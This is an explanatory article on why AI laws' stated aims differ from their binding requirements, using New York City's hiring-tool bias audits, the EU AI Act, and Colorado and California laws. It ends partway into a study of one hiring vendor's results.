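# Stated aims and actual requirements in AI legislation

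## What a law says it is for and what it requires

AI legislation governs how companies and public bodies build, sell and use artificial intelligence. Most of it dates from after 2020. Legislators have justified it with large aims, such as ending discrimination in hiring, protecting fundamental rights or preventing catastrophe. The provisions that bind companies tend to require something smaller, like a yearly statistic, a technical file or a published plan. A company can comply fully without much reducing the original harm. But a modest requirement can also have a considerable effect, for instance when an employer changes its methods because it is embarrassed by a statistic it had to publish.

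A law's *stated aim* is the reason lawmakers publicly gave for it. Its *operative provisions* are the parts that bind someone. The *gap* is the difference between the stated aim and what those provisions would achieve if everyone obeyed them. Much of the evidence on such gaps comes from New York City, the European Union (EU), Colorado and California.

### The four laws in December 2026

New York's City Council passed a law in November 2021 on automated employment decision tools, the legal term for software that substantially assists or replaces a human decision on hiring or promotion. The law's supporters presented it as protection against discrimination by such software. It took effect on 1 January 2023, and the city has enforced it since July of that year.

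The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024 to improve its internal market and promote trustworthy AI while protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. Parts of it already apply, including bans on certain practices. The heaviest duties, which fall on "high-risk" systems, will start only in December 2027 and August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026.

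Colorado's AI Act of 2024 was meant to protect consumers from "algorithmic discrimination", meaning unlawful differential treatment or impact on grounds such as race or disability. It never took effect. On 14 May 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, based on transparency and consumer rights. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the new law applies from 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company x.AI delays it.

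In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill to prevent catastrophic harm from the most capable AI models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In September 2025 he signed a successor, SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. SB 53 has a similar aim but relies mainly on requiring large developers to publish their own safety frameworks, describing how they assess and limit catastrophic risk.

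### Where legislators put their reasons

A law's title comes first and is supposed to be plain. The European Union's *Joint Practical Guide*, a manual for people who draft EU legislation, asks for a title that indicates the subject and does not mislead the reader about the content. American bills often have a second, popular name that includes a promise. SB 1047, for example, was called the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act. The New York City Council's *A Local Law to amend the administrative code* (2021) has no such promise in its title, which continues "in relation to automated employment decision tools" and is followed immediately by definitions. The law has no purpose clause, so readers have to look for its stated aim in its supporters' public arguments.

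EU legislators give their reasons for a law in *recitals*, numbered paragraphs between the title and the articles. Regulations must state reasons so that the people they affect can see why the institutions acted and the EU's Court of Justice can review the decision. Under the drafting guide, recitals may not contain rules or political exhortations, and their wording must not be open to confusion with a binding article. For a law of general application, drafters may describe the general situation and the objectives without recounting or assessing the facts behind the law. They can therefore state an aim in a recital without showing that the articles will serve it.

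The European Court of Justice considered the legal force of a preamble in *Criminal proceedings against Gunnar Nilsson, Per Olov Hagelgren and Solweig Arrborn* (1998). Swedish prosecutors had charged three people over the insemination of cattle with semen from Belgian Blue bulls, a breed with a gene for excessive muscle growth, because Swedish rules prohibited breeding likely to make animals suffer. An EU directive, however, barred member states from restricting the semen of purebred bulls that another member state had tested and accepted. The Swedish court asked whether the directive's preamble allowed a national exception, and the European judges answered that it did not. They held that a preamble "has no binding legal force" and that nobody can rely on it to justify departing from a law's provisions. They added that the passage did not contradict the directive's provisions.

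American courts treat purpose clauses in much the same way. In *Sturgeon v. Frost* (2019), the US Supreme Court wrote that a statement of purpose cannot override a statute's operative language. In *People v. Canty* (2004), the California Supreme Court said that such statements can help interpret a statute but do not confer power or determine rights. So a company does not break a law merely by frustrating its purpose. The purpose matters when the wording of a duty is unclear and a judge has to choose between readings, which could happen often with duties as loose as "reasonable care".

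Whether someone could breach a sentence in a statute is a better test of whether it states a requirement than where the sentence appears. Under the drafting guide, wishes and declarations do not belong in the articles, yet the AI Act states its purpose in Article 1. In the official text on the European Commission's *Article 1* page, the first paragraph, which no company could violate, covers the internal market, the uptake of trustworthy AI, the protection of fundamental rights and support for innovation. The article then lists the rules that the Act lays down.

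Statements outside a law's text have even less legal force. American courts sometimes consult sponsors' speeches and press releases when a statute is ambiguous, but judges disagree about how much they should count. A governor's signing message records the view of one official who did not write the bill. When Governor Polis signed the 2024 Colorado law, he issued a letter that set out his reservations and urged legislators to revise it. A veto leaves no statute to interpret, but the veto message may be the clearest public account of what the governor thought the bill would fail to do.

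A legislature has many members and no single motive, so none of these statements shows what it "really" wanted. Eighteen council members put their names to the New York bill. According to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*, the 2026 replacement had broad support in both parties. Its supporters may have had different reasons, since some legislators may vote for a narrow rule because they want nothing broader, and others because they hope to extend it later. Private intentions are mostly not on record, so the comparison has to be between the public justification and the rule, and a wide gap between them does not prove bad faith.

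### The parts that bind

A binding rule has five parts: its scope, the duty it imposes, the proof of compliance it requires, the enforcer and penalty, and the date it takes effect. Changing any of them can alter what the law achieves, even if its stated aim stays the same.

A law's *scope* determines which people and systems it covers. In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan (2026) compared Colorado's new law with California's privacy rules on automated decisions, which start on the same day and are separate from SB 53. California's rules cover a system only if a business uses its output to make a significant decision without human involvement. Colorado's law covers software that makes, guides or assists a decision, if the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. For example, a program might rank job applicants for a recruiter who understands the ranking, weighs it against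 other information and has the authority to ignore it. If the ranking sways the result, only Colorado's law covers the program. A small firm can also be exempt from California's rules if it falls below all of their thresholds, while Colorado's law has no such exclusion.

The *duty* is what those within the scope must do. In New York an employer may not use a covered tool unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results, but the law sets no passing score. Colorado's 2024 law was much more open-ended. It required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination, as described in WashU Law's *Comprehensive Schemes*. The replacement drops that duty, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026).

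Changing a verb can also change what a law requires without changing its stated aim. The AI Act originally required companies to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of "AI literacy", roughly the skills to make informed decisions about using AI. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, instead requires them to take measures that support the development of AI literacy. The recital that explains the change still calls literacy a strategic priority.

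*Proof* is the evidence that a company has done its duty. New York relies on the auditor's report and the published summary. Under the AI Act, a maker of a high-risk system that follows a harmonised standard, a European technical standard, is legally presumed to meet the matching requirement. Much of what the Act requires in practice therefore depends on standards bodies, which by October 2026 had published one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still preparing the rest. Because companies prepare for the check they expect, the form of proof can matter more than the wording of the duty.

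Drafters sometimes put parts of a duty or its proof in the definitions, where readers can miss them. The EU guide warns against this. In New York's law, for example, the definition of "bias audit" sets the audit's minimum content, which is a test for disparate impact across categories that employers already report to the federal government. The section on requirements does not include this test.

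The *enforcer and penalty* determine what a breach costs. New York's city lawyers may bring proceedings, and the fine is at most $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for later ones. Each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. Colorado's 2024 law allowed only the state attorney general to enforce it, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. It therefore gave injured people no private right of action, meaning they could not sue under the law themselves. The AI Act's fines reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher.

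An official's promise about enforcement is more like a recital than a rule. In October 2026, Colorado's attorney general circulated draft rules for the new law and offered in the cover letter to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, Crenshaw (2026) objected in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that such a statement does not bind later enforcement decisions. The Chamber wanted a later compliance date or, failing that, the policy written into the rules.

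A provision binds nobody until its starting date. Colorado moved the start of its 2024 law from February to June 2026, then repealed the law less than seven weeks before the new date. The Council of the European Union's *Voting result* (2026) records that the EU adopted an amendment to its AI Act on 29 June 2026. The law firm Cooley dates the amendment's entry into force to 27 July, six days before the Act's general starting date of 2 August. The amendment's first recital repeats the Act's aims almost word for word.

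### Supposing that everyone obeys

One way to compare a law's aim with its requirements is to assume that every person and company it covers does exactly what its operative provisions require, on time, and nothing more. The questions are then how much of the harm named in the aim would remain, and what else would change for people or conduct outside the stated aim. This deliberately leaves out enforcement, because a law's requirements may match its aim even if nobody checks compliance, or fall well short of it even if inspectors are excellent.

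A *shortfall* is a gap in which full compliance would leave much of the stated harm untouched. For example, a town that wants to prevent drowning might require a fence around every public pool. If most of the town's drownings happen in the river, they would continue even if every pool had a fence.

*Substitution* is a gap in which the law requires something easier to check instead of its stated aim. For example, a health department that wants to prevent food poisoning might order restaurants to keep a signed cleaning log. An inspector can check for a signature in seconds, but the kitchen can be dirty even when the log is complete.

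*Overreach* occurs when a law applies to conduct that its stated aim does not cover. For example, a council that wants to stop bars from keeping people awake might order every business to close at ten, including the all-night pharmacy.

One law can combine these. Substituting a checkable requirement for the aim may leave only a small shortfall. If restaurants that keep cleaning logs do clean more, requiring logs may achieve most of what the health department wanted. Judging how closely the requirement tracks the aim takes evidence beyond the text of the law.

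Other laws make a new law's effect harder to estimate. New York City's statute preserves job candidates' existing rights to sue and the powers of the city's human rights commission, so an audit that changes nothing by itself might still supply evidence for a discrimination claim. A fair estimate compares outcomes with and without the new law, assuming all other existing laws remain in force.

When a law's duties are vague, the gap between its stated aim and its requirements can only be given as a range. Full compliance with a duty to publish a summary is easy to picture, but full compliance with a duty of reasonable care depends on what courts and officials accept as reasonable. Colorado's law never took effect, so nobody found out what they would have accepted there. The more broadly such a duty is read, the smaller the gap.

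When a law has several aims, its requirements need to be compared with each aim separately. The AI Act is meant both to create a single market for AI and to protect fundamental rights, and a requirement can serve one aim far better than the other. For example, a technical file in a standard format may help a manufacturer a lot in selling the same product in 27 EU countries but do little for a rejected job applicant.

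## Why laws promise one thing and require another

Scholars have offered at least five explanations for gaps between what a law promises and what it requires. Lawmakers may care mainly about the promise. They may have compromised with people who wanted something else. They may have lacked the legal power, or the knowledge, to write a rule that matched the promise more closely. Or they may have chosen a procedural rule on purpose, expecting it to change how companies behave. Much of the evidence comes from older fields, such as environmental and employment law. Each explanation leads to different expectations about enforcement, public disappointment and later amendment.

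### Symbolic legislation

The political scientist Murray Edelman argued in the 1960s that a regulatory law can reassure a large, poorly organised public while well-organised groups keep most of the material benefits. In *The Pathology of Symbolic Legislation* (1990), the legal scholar John Dwyer argued that legislators get credit for an ambitious goal as soon as they vote for it, while the costs arrive later, when an agency has to order particular companies to do particular things. A legislator who wants to be popular therefore has little reason to work out how to reach the goal.

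The US Clean Air Act is the usual example. Section 112 told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to list hazardous air pollutants, but gave it no guidance on how to judge which ones were hazardous. Once the EPA listed a pollutant, it had to issue very strict rules on a short deadline. Graham, in *The Failure of Agency-Forcing*, blamed this combination for the lack of results. The EPA set standards for only seven substances in two decades, according to *Regulation of Hazardous Air Pollutants Under the New Clean Air Act* (Wichers, Cooke and colleagues, 1992). In 1990 Congress rewrote the section to require standards for more than 100 pollutants named in the Act.

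Giovinazzo (2006) argued in *Defending Overstatement* that impossible commands can still be useful. Section 109 of the same Act requires the EPA to set air-quality standards on health grounds alone, ignoring cost. Ozone has no clear safe level, so a literal reading would require a limit of zero and the closure of every power plant. The EPA set the limit well above zero, and industry groups argued that it must have been weighing costs and should be free to do so. In 2001 the Supreme Court unanimously held that the Act did not allow the EPA to consider costs when setting the standards. Giovinazzo thinks Congress deliberately overstated the duty because it expected companies to resist. The EPA could not use cost or uncertainty as an excuse for doing nothing. Once it had set a standard, the EPA and the states could consider costs when deciding how to meet that standard.

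The EPA could avoid section 112's strict rules by not listing a pollutant, but section 109 requires it to review its standards every five years. This difference may explain the results.

Giovinazzo's defence works only when an ambitious goal is legally binding, as the Clean Air Act's impossible goal is. The largest promises of AI laws tend to appear in titles, recitals and speeches, which cannot legally bind an agency.

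If an AI law is mainly symbolic, its enforcers will probably get little money and face little pressure to act, because legislators have already benefited from passing it. Murray Edelman's theory implies that most of the public would stay content, at least until a scandal. Legislators would probably amend the law when it was about to cost somebody money, and the amendment could be symbolic too. As the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, has pointed out, politicians can campaign for "regulatory reform" without taking the risk of removing any particular protection.

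### Bargains between groups with different motives

*Bootleggers and Baptists* (Yandle, 1983) takes its title from American laws that closed bars on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws on moral grounds, while bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, supported them because their legal competitors had to shut. Yandle was then executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer-protection and competition agency. Earlier in his career, he had set out to teach regulators some economics and was surprised to find that some industries feared losing the costly rules he wanted to remove.

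In such a coalition, one group provides a reason that the public can accept, and the other gets a commercial advantage from the details. They have to agree on a text but not on its purpose. Yandle thought that regulators had their own preference for simple, uniform rules, which are easier to enforce and leave fewer chances for mistakes. Petrochemical plants, for example, had to cut emissions by the same percentage at every smokestack, although a single target for the whole plant would have achieved the same reduction much more cheaply.

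Some kinds of AI rule are easier to agree on than others. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) compares a ban on police use of facial recognition with a duty to disclose that use. Lawmakers must broadly agree that the technology does more harm than good to pass a ban, but they only have to agree that the public has an interest in knowing about its use to pass a disclosure rule. A coalition that wants a ban can therefore end up with a disclosure rule while keeping its original arguments.

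Companies may push for stricter or looser rules. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed licensing to the US Senate in 2023, and Guha and colleagues warn that licences can protect large companies from smaller ones that cannot afford to comply. Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, describe pressure for looser rules. When Anthropic commented on California's SB 1047 in 2024, it cited the "nascency" of the science of AI evaluation as a reason not to legislate too prescriptively. Yew and Judge argue that companies' own evaluations can also steer regulators towards voluntary standards, though they do not claim that the evaluations are useless as safety measures.

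Almost every law benefits somebody, so a company's gain from a rule does not prove that the company shaped it. The theory is more useful for predicting what happens after a law passes. A bargain that took a lot of effort to reach should be hard to undo. Yandle expected paperwork to be the easiest thing to cut, because cutting it saves companies and officials time and leaves the bargain intact. But in AI laws the paperwork is often the main duty, so cutting it could upset the bargain.

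Larger changes should follow when new technology, new information or changing costs give one side a reason to reopen the deal. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), Yandle added that social regulation needs support from both groups to last. A law should therefore be vulnerable once either group leaves. A change of government may also matter. *Bootleggers & Baptists: The Experience of Another Regulatory Economist* (2018), a working paper based on service in several US administrations, describes how the moral arguments that win can vary greatly between administrations. The people most likely to feel let down are the campaigners whose reasons appear in the law's title, because its detailed requirements favor their allies.

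### Limits on legal power

A legislature can act only within its powers, so it may approach a problem through whichever company, product or transaction it can regulate. New York City, for example, put the duty to comply on employers because it lacked power over software vendors, and the EU relied largely on its power to regulate the internal market. These limits apply to what a law requires, but its supporters can still describe the whole problem when they explain why they want it.

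Agencies have a similar difficulty. Guha and colleagues list eight US federal bodies that already oversee some uses of AI, in areas including medical devices, hiring, housing and self-driving cars, but none of them has authority over all uses.

Officials who would rather not act can also claim that they lack the power to. In 2003 the EPA said the Clean Air Act gave it no authority to regulate carbon dioxide, and a federal appeals court upheld its refusal in 2005. Giovinazzo called this foot-dragging. The Supreme Court ruled in 2007 that the Act did cover greenhouse gases.

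When a legislature says it lacked the power to require more, one way to test that explanation is to check whether it used all the power it had. New York's lack of power over vendors may explain why the duty fell on employers, but it does not explain why the law set no passing score for them.

When a law requires less than it promises because the legislature's powers are limited, enforcement can still be vigorous within the narrow area the law covers. People unaware of these limits would complain about harms outside that area. The legislature could do little to close the gap by amending the law. A court would have to recognise wider powers, or a legislature that already has them would have to act.

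### Limits on knowledge

Lawmakers may know what harm they want to prevent but not how to measure it, so they require something that companies can measure instead. This is a common way for a law's requirements to depart from its aim. Guha and colleagues, lawyers and computer scientists based mainly at Stanford University, use the term "regulatory alignment problem" for the wider difficulty that a rule may fail to reduce the harm it targets or may conflict with another goal. For instance, checking for racial bias requires data on race, but US privacy law limits the personal data that federal agencies may collect. When a presidential order required agencies to assess racial disparities, 21 of 25 reported that data problems got in the way.

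They examined four common proposals: disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing.

Rules that require disclosure to the public are easy to enact because an agency can ask for everything "relevant" without understanding the technology in detail. Guha and colleagues argue that disclosure works best when people can understand the information, act on it and check it. Nutrition labels in the United States are poorly checked. In 1994 government auditors concluded that the accuracy of about 500,000 labels would depend largely on the food industry. AI developers may also be unable to disclose what a law requires, since nobody can reliably list the future harms of a system with many possible uses.

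Even a simple list can be hard to produce. A 2020 presidential order told federal agencies to publish inventories of their AI uses, but at most half of the agencies that demonstrably used AI published one. US Customs and Border Protection at first left out its facial scanning of travellers.

Registration gives the government information, but someone has to decide which systems to register. Danger is hard to measure, so many proposals instead use a model's size or the amount of computation used to train it. But better methods can give smaller models similar abilities, and developers can add abilities after a model's release. Companies also design products to stay below thresholds. When the United States restricted exports of powerful chips to China, Nvidia made a slower version of its chip that fell under the limit.

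Registration has a mixed record in other fields. Mandatory registration reduced misreporting by hedge funds, but almost 55% of a sample of US clinical trials broke federal rules on reporting their results. The penalties could reach thousands of dollars a day, yet officials had avoided punishing anyone.

Licensing prohibits an activity until the government approves it, so regulators have to know in advance what an acceptable system looks like. Car crash tests are based on common accidents, but a general-purpose AI model has no typical use on which to base a test. Developers also update models often, and someone has to decide which updates need a new licence. Licensing is more practical for narrower products. By August 2024, the US Food and Drug Administration had approved 950 medical devices that use AI, though even these may become less accurate over time or with a different group of patients.

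Auditing means checking a system against a standard. In finance, uniform rules govern both companies' reports and auditors' checks. Guha and colleagues found a large gap between the values that regulators want AI auditors to assess, such as privacy and transparency, and the methods available for assessing them. Auditors also need to be independent of the companies that pay them. Under a definition borrowed from accounting, an independent auditor may accept a fee for the audit but no other payment from the company.

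A precise number does not solve the problem by itself. Many companies test their hiring software against the *four-fifths rule*, a US rule of thumb that flags possible discrimination when a group's selection rate is less than 80% of the highest group's rate. Developers commonly satisfy the rule by removing information that correlates strongly with race or sex. If that information also best predicted job performance, the software may become less accurate without becoming fairer. The rule is only guidance, and discrimination law covers more than the rule measures.

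Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023), a short version of the same researchers' argument, recommends reporting systems for harmful incidents and outside audits supervised by the government. These would let officials learn about the risks without drastically increasing their own staff and budgets.

Lack of knowledge is a good explanation only if lawmakers chose the best measure available. If they did, we would expect officials to enforce the parts of the law they can count and struggle with the rest. The published figures would look satisfactory while people still reported harm. Legislators might delay a duty because the technical standards were not ready, but we would expect better measurements to lead eventually to more precise requirements. If the measurements improve and the law stays the same, one of the other explanations is more likely.

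### Procedure as a deliberate choice

Lawmakers may require a procedure because they expect it to work. In 2003, Cary Coglianese and David Lazer, who study regulation and public policy, made the case for what they called *management-based regulation*. Ordering companies to use a particular technology requires officials to know the best solution for every company, and setting a result that companies must achieve requires officials to be able to measure it. Where officials can do neither, they can order each company to study its own risks, write a plan and keep records of carrying it out.

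Food safety is a standard example. A processor has to find where its food could become contaminated, decide how to control each risk, and monitor the controls. The company knows its production line far better than an inspector does, and examining it may reveal problems nobody had looked for. The inspector can then check whether the company is following its own plan.

Companies may produce the documents and change nothing else. The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how American employers responded to civil rights laws, which banned discrimination but gave little detail on how to comply. Employers set up equal-opportunity offices, written policies and complaint procedures. Edelman found that judges increasingly treated these as evidence of fair treatment, often without asking whether they worked, so the employers' own idea of compliance in effect became part of the law.

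Ari Waldman, a law professor, reached a similar conclusion about privacy after interviewing people at technology companies. Compliance staff and outside vendors had turned legal duties into forms and checklists that had little effect on how engineers designed products.

Research on AI companies is less conclusive. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of staff who try to make AI systems fair, safe or transparent. The staff had become more aware of the issues, and their work was more professional and routine. But they often lacked training and support from their organisations, and the tools did not fit particular products well. Most studies relied on interviews, and only two included controlled experiments, so they are better evidence of how people work than of whether harm fell. Deng and colleagues, five of whom work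 at Microsoft Research, want regulators to favour real accountability over procedural compliance. They also think the prospect of regulation can encourage companies to build expertise.

Defenders of procedural rules can reply that documents change conduct when someone capable reads them. Guha and colleagues cite a study in which disclosure requirements led hedge funds to change their internal governance and report more accurately, even without enforcement by regulators, apparently because the funds had sophisticated investors. Job applicants rarely have such expertise or as much choice, so a procedural AI law probably needs an official, a court or a specialist organisation to read the documents. The judges Lauren Edelman studied had the authority to do this but often accepted the documents at face value.

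If the deliberate choice works, inspectors will examine plans closely but issue few fines. The public may still be disappointed, because improvements inside companies are hard to see. Legislators should keep the procedures and add detail as they learn from them. Compliance only on paper would also produce complete files and few fines, so enforcement figures cannot distinguish success from failure without evidence of what companies changed.

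### The rival predictions

More than one explanation can apply to the same law. Legislators might want credit, for example, and also lack a good way to measure discrimination. The explanations differ most in what they predict about later amendments.

| Explanation | Enforcement | Public reaction | Amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic legislation | Weak, with little money or pressure | Calm until a scandal | Delay or a new gesture when costs approach |
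| Coalition bargaining | Steady where the rules are simple | Campaigners feel let down | Rare until costs, technology or information change |
| Limited legal power | Possibly strong, within a narrow area | Complaints about harms outside that area | Little change until a court or another legislature acts |
| Limited knowledge | Concentrated on what officials can count | Complaints despite good figures | Delay until standards are ready, then more precise duties |
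| Deliberate choice of procedure | Close inspection and few fines | Doubt, because improvements are hard to see | Procedures stay and become more detailed |

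## New York City's bias audit: what it measures and what it misses

Local Law 144, New York City's statute on automated employment decision tools, has no purpose clause, but the City Council stated the law's aim in a press release on the day of the vote. The New York City Council (2021) said that employers may not know how their hiring software works, or that it can reproduce biases already in the labour market. It said that publishing a summary of an independent audit "could serve to prevent the use of tools with implicit biases". It also said that the law should protect residents from bias and promote equal opportunities regardless of gender or skin colour. Laurie Cumbo, the main sponsor, had described a broader aim a year earlier. SHRM, an association of human-resources professionals, quoted her as wanting equality "in all forms of our hiring practices".

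The Council did not explain how publishing audit results would stop an employer from using a biased tool. Critics had raised this problem while the bill was still a draft. That version required vendors to have a recent audit before selling a tool. Cahn (2020), of the privacy group S.T.O.P., pointed out that a vendor whose audit found bias could still sell its product. The New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU 2020) opposed the draft because it would "give cover to vendors" of discriminatory systems. In BetaNYC's *Sale of Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2020), a coalition of civil rights and labour groups asked the Council to make employers and vendors measure disparities, remedy them and consider less discriminatory alternatives. The Council later moved the audit duty from vendors to employers, but it did not require employers to remedy the disparities an audit found.

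### What the auditor calculates

The statute requires a test for disparate impact, meaning a lower success rate for one group than for another, but gives no formula. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) supplied the formulas in a rule, which appears with the statute in New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021). For software that picks candidates or sorts them into classes, the auditor calculates two figures:

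- *selection rate* = people in a category who advance ÷ people in that category who applied
- *impact ratio* = the category's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most-selected category

If 40 of 100 Hispanic women get an interview, their selection rate is 40%. If the most-selected group's rate is 50%, the impact ratio for Hispanic women is 0.8.

Other software gives each candidate a score and lets the employer choose the cut-off. The auditor then finds the median score of all applicants and calculates each category's *scoring rate*, the share of its members who scored above the median. A category's impact ratio is its scoring rate divided by the highest scoring rate of any category.

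Using the median makes the calculation simple, but employers set their own cut-offs, which may be much higher. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median, so the audit gives a ratio of 1.0. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 16 of them are men, women advance at a quarter of the men's rate, which the audit would not show.

The auditor repeats the calculation for two sexes, seven racial or ethnic categories, and the 14 combinations of sex and race, so a full audit contains 23 impact ratios. The auditor may omit the ratio for any category that makes up less than 2% of the data, but must explain why and publish the category's size and rate.

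Combinations of sex and race can reveal disparities that the broader categories hide, but they often involve very few people. In the department's worked example of a program that screens résumés, every ratio for sex alone or race alone is above 0.8, while the ratio for Native American women is 0.789. The program selected 7 of the 17 women in that group, and one more selection would have raised the ratio to 0.90.

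Before using the tool, the employer must publish a summary of the audit in the jobs section of its website, or link to one there. The summary gives the date of the audit, the source of the data, and the number of applicants, rate and ratio for each category. It also gives the number of people whose sex or race the auditor did not know. The employer must keep the summary online for at least six months after it last uses the tool, but the full audit can remain private.

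### No passing level and no duty to repair

The law does not require an audit to show that a tool would not discriminate, although *A new bill would limit employers' use of A.I. hiring tools* (O'Brien, 2021) reported that audits would have to show this. DCWP's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), tells employers whose audits seem to indicate a disparate impact that the law "does not require any specific actions based on the results".

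In a second worked example in the rule, an employer uses software to score 168 applicants for "culture fit". Only 3 of the 12 Asian women (25%) score above the median, compared with 75% of Hispanic men, so the impact ratio for Asian women is 0.33. The ratio for white applicants as a whole is 0.58. An employer with these results could publish them and keep using the software without breaking Local Law 144.

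The obvious passing level was 0.8, the figure in the four-fifths rule. The department said its calculations were consistent with the federal guidelines that contain the rule, but it set no threshold. There are reasonable arguments for that choice. The rule is only guidance, and with small groups, chance can push a ratio below 0.8. Rejection rates can also differ greatly when the ratio is above 0.8. If 98% of one group and 80% of another advance, the ratio is 0.82, but members of the second group are ten times as likely to be rejected.

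These arguments are stronger against an automatic ban at 0.8 than against milder requirements, such as making the employer investigate a low ratio or explain it publicly.

A candidate could still use a low ratio as evidence of discrimination under other laws. The department passes discrimination complaints to the city's Commission on Human Rights.

The law's other protection for applicants, advance notice, is similarly limited. Employers must tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The notice must allow candidates to request an alternative selection process, but under the department's rule, employers do not have to provide one.

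### Age and disability

The audit does not have to cover age or disability. An earlier draft of the law required audits to assess compliance with the city's whole civil rights law, including its protection of disabled people, according to *Amendments to Int. No. 1894* (2021), by the Center for Democracy and Technology and 19 other groups. The groups accepted that statistics work less well for disability than for race or sex, because disabilities vary widely and people experience the same disability differently. They wanted vendors to describe how they had designed their tools to account for biases that statistics would miss, and employers to offer other tests, but the final law requires neither.

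Age would be easier to count, although employers would have to ask applicants for it. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) cites research on the rule-making process, which found that industry lobbying contributed to the law's lack of attention to disability, pregnancy and age.

These omissions are not a gap if the audit is judged by the Council's press release, which mentioned only gender and skin colour. But the audit clearly falls short of Cumbo's standard of equality in all hiring, because even a perfect audit would not show whether software rejects older applicants.

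### How pooling hides a disparity

An audit may combine data from several employers that use the same tool. An employer can rely on a pooled audit if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool before. The department sets no minimum share of the data that the employer must contribute, and the employers need not have been hiring for the same type of position. Pooling helps small employers, which may have too few applicants for their own ratios to be meaningful. But combining results for different jobs can also hide discrimination in one of them.

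Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) illustrates the problem with warehouse and finance jobs. The following numbers are invented:

| | Black applicants who advance | White applicants who advance | Lower rate ÷ higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 120 of 200 (60%) | 60 of 100 (60%) | 1.0 |
| Finance job | 10 of 50 (20%) | 80 of 200 (40%) | 0.5 |
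| Both jobs pooled | 130 of 250 (52%) | 140 of 300 (46.7%) | 0.90 |

In the finance job, the software advances Black applicants at half the rate of white applicants. In the pooled figures, Black applicants advance at a higher rate than white applicants, and no ratio falls below 0.8. This happens because four-fifths of the Black applicants applied for the warehouse job, where most people advance, while two-thirds of the white applicants applied for the finance job, where most people do not. The pooled rates mix the software's decisions with the applicants' choice of job. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

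Pooling can also create a disparity where there is none. If 20% of each group had advanced for the finance job, neither job would have had a disparity, but the pooled rates would have been 52% for Black applicants and 33.3% for white applicants, a ratio of 0.64.

### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues collected all the audits they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering one tool and, where the report identified it, one position.

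At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. All the low ratios involved race, either alone or combined with sex. In an earlier study of 13 reports, Wright and colleagues found that 96% of ratios were above 0.8. Both findings can be true because an audit can have 23 ratios, so even if only 4% of ratios are low, many audits will contain one.

Missing data makes even the good results difficult to interpret. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants, and in several audits these applicants far outnumbered the rest. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much the missing data could change a group's selection rate. Suppose the software selected *s* of the *n* known members of a group, and there are *x* applicants whose group is unknown. If all the unknown applicants belonged to this group, its true selection rate could be anywhere between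 *s* ÷ (*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) ÷ (*n* + *x*).

The city's résumé-screening example includes 250 applicants whose race is unknown. The software selected 170 of the 390 applicants known to be Black, for a published impact ratio of 0.84. If all 250 unknown applicants were Black, the true ratio could be as low as 0.51 if the software selected none of them, or as high as 1.27 if it selected them all.

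On this assumption, 70% of the ratios in the published audits that disclosed the number of unknown applicants could have been below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is extreme, because the unknown applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When the researchers instead assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the share fell to 28%.

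The department forbids auditors to estimate applicants' race or sex when that data is missing. If there are too few real records for a statistically significant audit, auditors can use *test data* instead. The department has not defined statistical significance, and its only requirement for test data is that the summary explain why the auditor used it, where it came from and how it was produced.

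About 16% of the reports used test data. In one, the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function. In another, the test data produced the same selection rate for every group. Results like these may have no connection to how the software treats real people.

Three-quarters of the reports used records of real applicants, but readers often could not tell how many of those records came from the employer that had posted the audit. Gerchick and colleagues found reports from different employers with many identical figures. They thought it likely that reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington, all on tools from the vendor HireVue, drew on the same analyses. This could be legal under the city's rules on pooling data. For 62% of the audits, the researchers could not identify which job the employer used the tool for.

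Some vendors and auditors nevertheless drew strong conclusions. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the published version of the audit did not give the number of applicants in each group. Because the law has no pass mark, one auditor had to set its own, and it declared that tools had "passed" even where it lacked demographic data for most applicants.

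### One vendor's results, position by position

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) measured how much pooling can hide at a real vendor, pymetrics. The company screens applicants with online games that measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each client, it trains a model on the gameplay of at least 50 people who already do the job, then uses the model to decide whether to recommend each applicant. The study used records of 4,197,168 applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022.

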